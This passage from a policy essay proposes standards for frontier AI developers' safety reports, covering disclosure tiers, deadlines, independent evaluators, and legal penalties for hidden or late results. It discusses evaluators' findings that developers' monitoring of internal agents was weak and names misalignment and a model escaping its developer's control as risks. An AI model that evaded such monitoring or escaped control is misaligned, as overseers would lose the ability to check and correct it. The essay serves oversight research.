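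All of this could make reports too long to read. Anthropic's August risk report had 186 pages, and few people who might want to act on it will have read them all. A standard summary table at the front would help, with one row for each test showing the best score, margin of error, human comparison and threshold. The table would also make it harder for a developer to bury its worst result among more facts than readers can absorb, which is the problem Milgrom's buyer faces.

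An expert committee could revise the list of tests every six months, which is the best reason to keep the template out of the text of a law. Legislators could instead require developers to use the committee's latest version.

### When reports would be due

A report published on release day leaves no time for anyone to object before the release. The developer could publish it two weeks earlier, though a shorter wait might be enough for a minor update.

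Release is the wrong deadline for models that a developer uses internally. METR argued in January 2025 that testing AI models only before release is inadequate because they can be dangerous before public deployment. For these models, the deadline could be 30 days after staff start using the model widely. The standard would need a measurable definition of wide use, such as 100 employees using the model, or any agents working without supervision. Developers don't always accept binding rules on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts a complaint by one critic, Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on it.

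Developers should also report at regular intervals, even if they have released nothing. In its August report, which covered February to July 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests and answers. A report written on release day couldn't have included the gap, because the company hadn't noticed it yet.

### What the public and the government would see

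The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has already proposed how to divide up the results of biological tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question and general method, the models tested, an example task, the main findings, human scores for comparison, and the study's limitations |
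| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes the government | Specific weaknesses in a model, private test questions, and training data |

Even Tier 1 would improve on the model reports of spring 2025. None of the three that Reed and colleagues examined included an example question, and the Forum recommends publishing one with dangerous details blacked out. Tier 3 isn't always permanent, since a developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

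Experts disagreed more about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model's performance, but the Forum found too little consensus and put this in tier 2. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the general approach or the number of hours spent. Readers could then tell whether testers had made a serious effort, but not whether they had used the right methods. The tiers have no item for thresholds set in advance, which developers could safely publish.

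The Forum lets many items move between tiers depending on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer may publish only the overall risk level and keep most of the potentially harmful information private. Some experts would require more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability. There is a good safety reason for treating the two cases differently, but it lets developers withhold the most when their results are most worrying. The standard could limit this problem by always requiring developers to publish the score and the threshold, and by letting them withhold other details only if an outside evaluator confirms that those details support the published summary.

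Tier 2 needs an office to receive the reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass important findings to the agencies able to respond. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers often report a software flaw privately so that someone can fix it before criminals learn about it. If a developer found that its model could break into the software that runs power stations, for example, the government could use the same model to find and repair the flaws before attackers exploited them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions of a dangerous capability could lead some companies to report too little and others to overwhelm the office with trivial reports.

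Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on them, but it can also make scores less informative. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six developers competing for customers over 40 months. When all the benchmarks became private, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on ten of the 13 benchmarks but less closely on the other three. On those three, the hidden questions gave more credit for abilities the developers had already concentrated on. A simulated clinical test rewarded general reasoning at the expense of medical knowledge. An independent evaluator should therefore check that private questions measure what the public description claims.

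### Who would check the reports

Developers began giving outsiders much deeper access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI announced its own agreements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

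| Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |
| OpenAI (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) | Within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

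Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The company therefore shows it to outsiders, who publish evidence and conclusions. Evaluators in Anthropic's top two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction, as long as they don't reveal what it covers.

A review that METR published on October 20 shows what a company's own report can leave out. Anthropic had concluded in August that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is less reassuring because the next model will probably be more capable. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version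 of its report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Outside checks can also lead companies to fix problems. Two days later, METR published the results of a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

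The public may still learn little from an evaluator with excellent access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The nonprofit was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and slowing competitors might even be good for safety, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

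At least METR could tell readers that this had happened. In its report on four developers earlier in the year, METR stated that no redaction had mattered to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore trust the two reports to different degrees. The standard should require every evaluator to state whether redactions mattered to its conclusions.

The standard should also change who picks the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own, which worries some experts, according to Reuters. A developer could drop an evaluator for criticising it too harshly, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Evaluators would have less reason to be lenient if developers paid into a common fund and a public office assigned them. Evaluators would also need strong security, because one with access to several leading developers would be an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that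 attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

### What would bring in the law

Developers can also weaken a standard by changing their own thresholds. The standard would therefore require both of Zhu's remedies: a list of every material change and its direction, and a redline of the revised text. For a year after loosening a threshold, a developer would compare its results with both the old threshold and the new one.

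The threat itself needs as much care as the reports. The SEC used its reserve power over exchange rules only once in thirty years, so a power that officials may use if they wish can easily become an empty one. A legislature could instead pass the legal rule in advance and suspend it for any developer that meets the industry's standard. The rule would apply automatically if an evaluator showed that a developer had:

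- filed a report more than 30 days late
- left out a test or a run
- made a materially false statement
- loosened a threshold without listing the change

The developer would have a short time to appeal or to correct an honest mistake. If it failed to do either, it would need government approval for each release for the next two years. A developer that never adopted the standard would need this approval from the start. The penalty would fall only on the developer at fault, which avoids the free riding that weakens threats against a whole industry. Two years of good reports would end the penalty, giving the developer a reason to improve.

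The drawback is that a legislature has to pass the law first. Congress may not, but states have passed three laws on frontier AI, and one of those states could add a suspended rule to its law.

### One report from start to finish

A hypothetical developer, Alder, has a new model that might help people make biological weapons. Alder has to give the model a test of 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, on which human experts average 52%. Its staff first run the test quickly, and the model scores 49%. They then spend 300 hours on elicitation (trying to draw out the model's best performance), and it scores 61%.

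| Step | What Alder could do under a pledge alone | What the threat adds |
|---|---|---|
| March 1: Alder registers the test and a danger threshold of 55% | Choose the threshold after seeing the score | A missing entry brings in the legal rule |
| March 20: the quick run scores 49% | Stop there and publish 49% | A low-effort result would stand out in the report |
| April 10: staff start using the model widely | Report nothing until release | The government must have a report by May 10 |
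| May 5: the thorough run scores 61% | Leave this run out | Evaluators compare the reported runs with Alder's computer logs |
| June 1: Alder publishes its report, two weeks before release | Publish a month after release | Lateness brings in the legal rule |
| August 1: Alder raises its threshold to 65% | Announce that it has "updated" the threshold | Alder must list the change as looser and show that 61% fails the old threshold |

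With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The quick run scored 49%, so the true figure could be as high as 56%, which is above the threshold. The standard should let a developer claim that its model lacks an ability only if the whole range is below the threshold. The developer could not have made that claim even from the quick run.

The public report gives both scores with their margins of error, the experts' average, the threshold and the hours spent on elicitation. It includes one question with the name of the virus blacked out. Officials and trusted researchers get the full methods. If the testers found a way around the model's safeguards, only Alder, its evaluator and the government learn how it works until Alder has blocked it.

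Whether Alder reports honestly depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. Suppose publishing the 61% costs it $10 million in sales, and two years of government approval would cost another $15 million. Evaluators with access to the logs have a 60% chance of finding the hidden run. If discovery always brings in the legal rule, hiding the run costs on average

0.6 × ($10 million + $15 million) = $15 million

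This is more than the $10 million cost of publishing, so Alder publishes. But if Alder thinks officials would apply the rule only one time in five, hiding costs

0.6 × ($10 million + 0.2 × $15 million) = $7.8 million

Now Alder hides the run, although the evaluators are just as good and the penalty is just as large. Alder would be better off publishing only if the chance that officials apply the rule were above 44%. If the evaluators had only a 40% chance of finding the run, Alder would be indifferent between publishing and hiding it even if officials were certain to apply the rule.

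### An industry body on the model of FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026 an industry body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business.

Such a body could hire specialists and revise a list of tests quickly. It would have power over developers if the law made membership compulsory. Otherwise, it would resemble the private equity association behind the Walker guidelines, which couldn't discipline companies that had never joined.

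A bigger worry is that each AI developer would have a lot of influence over the body's rules, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while FINRA oversees thousands of brokers. Floor traders had similar influence at the New York Stock Exchange when it refused to ban stock pools. The largest AI developers already work together on policy. When the White House drafted a framework for voluntary reviews before release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. An AI version of FINRA would need a majority of independent board members and a regulator willing to overrule it.

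### Reporting through securities law

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose using the existing reporting system for public companies. A company would report a serious AI incident within four business days and describe its AI risks and controls in every annual report. They model this on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which they think has made companies report incidents faster and more comparably. Companies adapted to that rule easily because SEC guidance had prepared them for it since 2011. This is an encouraging precedent for a standard that starts out without the force of law.

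Strauss and colleagues also proposed making it harder for large companies to stay private, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both private at the time and most of these rules did not apply to them. Anthropic has since gone public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), so its reports to investors now fall under securities law.

Existing reports are discouraging. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 announcements about AI that US companies had filed with the SEC since November 2022. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and few covered safety. A language model rated two thirds of the announcements as positive in tone.

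Companies have to discuss their main risks in their annual reports, and more of these reports now mention AI, but few give much detail. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to sort passages from 9,821 annual reports by UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But in 2025 only 4.3% of all reports gave a substantive account of that risk, with a specific mechanism and concrete controls or targets. They give the example of a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law by a given date. Across all the years, they could confirm only four reports that described harm AI had caused.

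Whether a statement is vague or substantive is partly a matter of judgement, and only one person labelled the passages that Jaworski and Sutton used to check the model. Also, most of the companies use AI rather than develop it. But UK law already requires companies to describe their principal risks, and for AI this has mostly produced short mentions. A similar duty on developers would probably produce the same result unless it specified which tests to report.

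Securities law also has the wrong trigger for dangerous capabilities. Strauss and colleagues want companies to report effects on their operations, customers or finances, rather than "an abstract AI capability". Suppose Alder's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $10 billion of damage, and courts would make Alder pay a tenth of it. The expected cost to its shareholders is $1 million. If Alder's revenue is $10 billion, that is 0.01% of a year's sales, and its lawyers might well decide that the test result isn't material. The law would require a report after a disaster, too late to prevent it. Securities law is more useful against lies, because a developer that makes false claims to investors about its safety tests can face a fraud case.

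### A federal statute

Anthropic's draft bill would give developers duties that don't depend on their investors. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks and publish a report on each new model. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

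The bill has much of what the standard needs, but its threat is weak. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Alder's hidden score of 61% suggests its model could help with dangerous work, but the score probably wouldn't prove that a disaster was near. The evaluators might not have to report the score within 72 hours.

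The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so thezvi wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing. Anthropic told The Next Web in October that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the wording. If the final version still overrode the state laws, it could replace developers' current legal duties with a threat that a judge would rarely let the government carry out.

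Nobody has tested how developers would respond to a statute like this, even in a simulation. Dave and colleagues simulated a regulator that could order developers to disclose safety information, but they chose the order's effects themselves, so that it boosted the developer's public safety messages and made its research 5% less efficient. They list disclosure laws among the topics their simulation could study next, including whether developers would change their behaviour or only how they present it.

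Parts of the three proposals could be combined. An industry body could write the template and keep the list of tests up to date, and a statute could make membership compulsory, assign the evaluators and penalise false reports. This is close to the division of labour Mahoney proposed for stock exchanges and the SEC. Securities law would then protect investors from false claims about safety, but the public would not have to rely on it to learn what a model can do.
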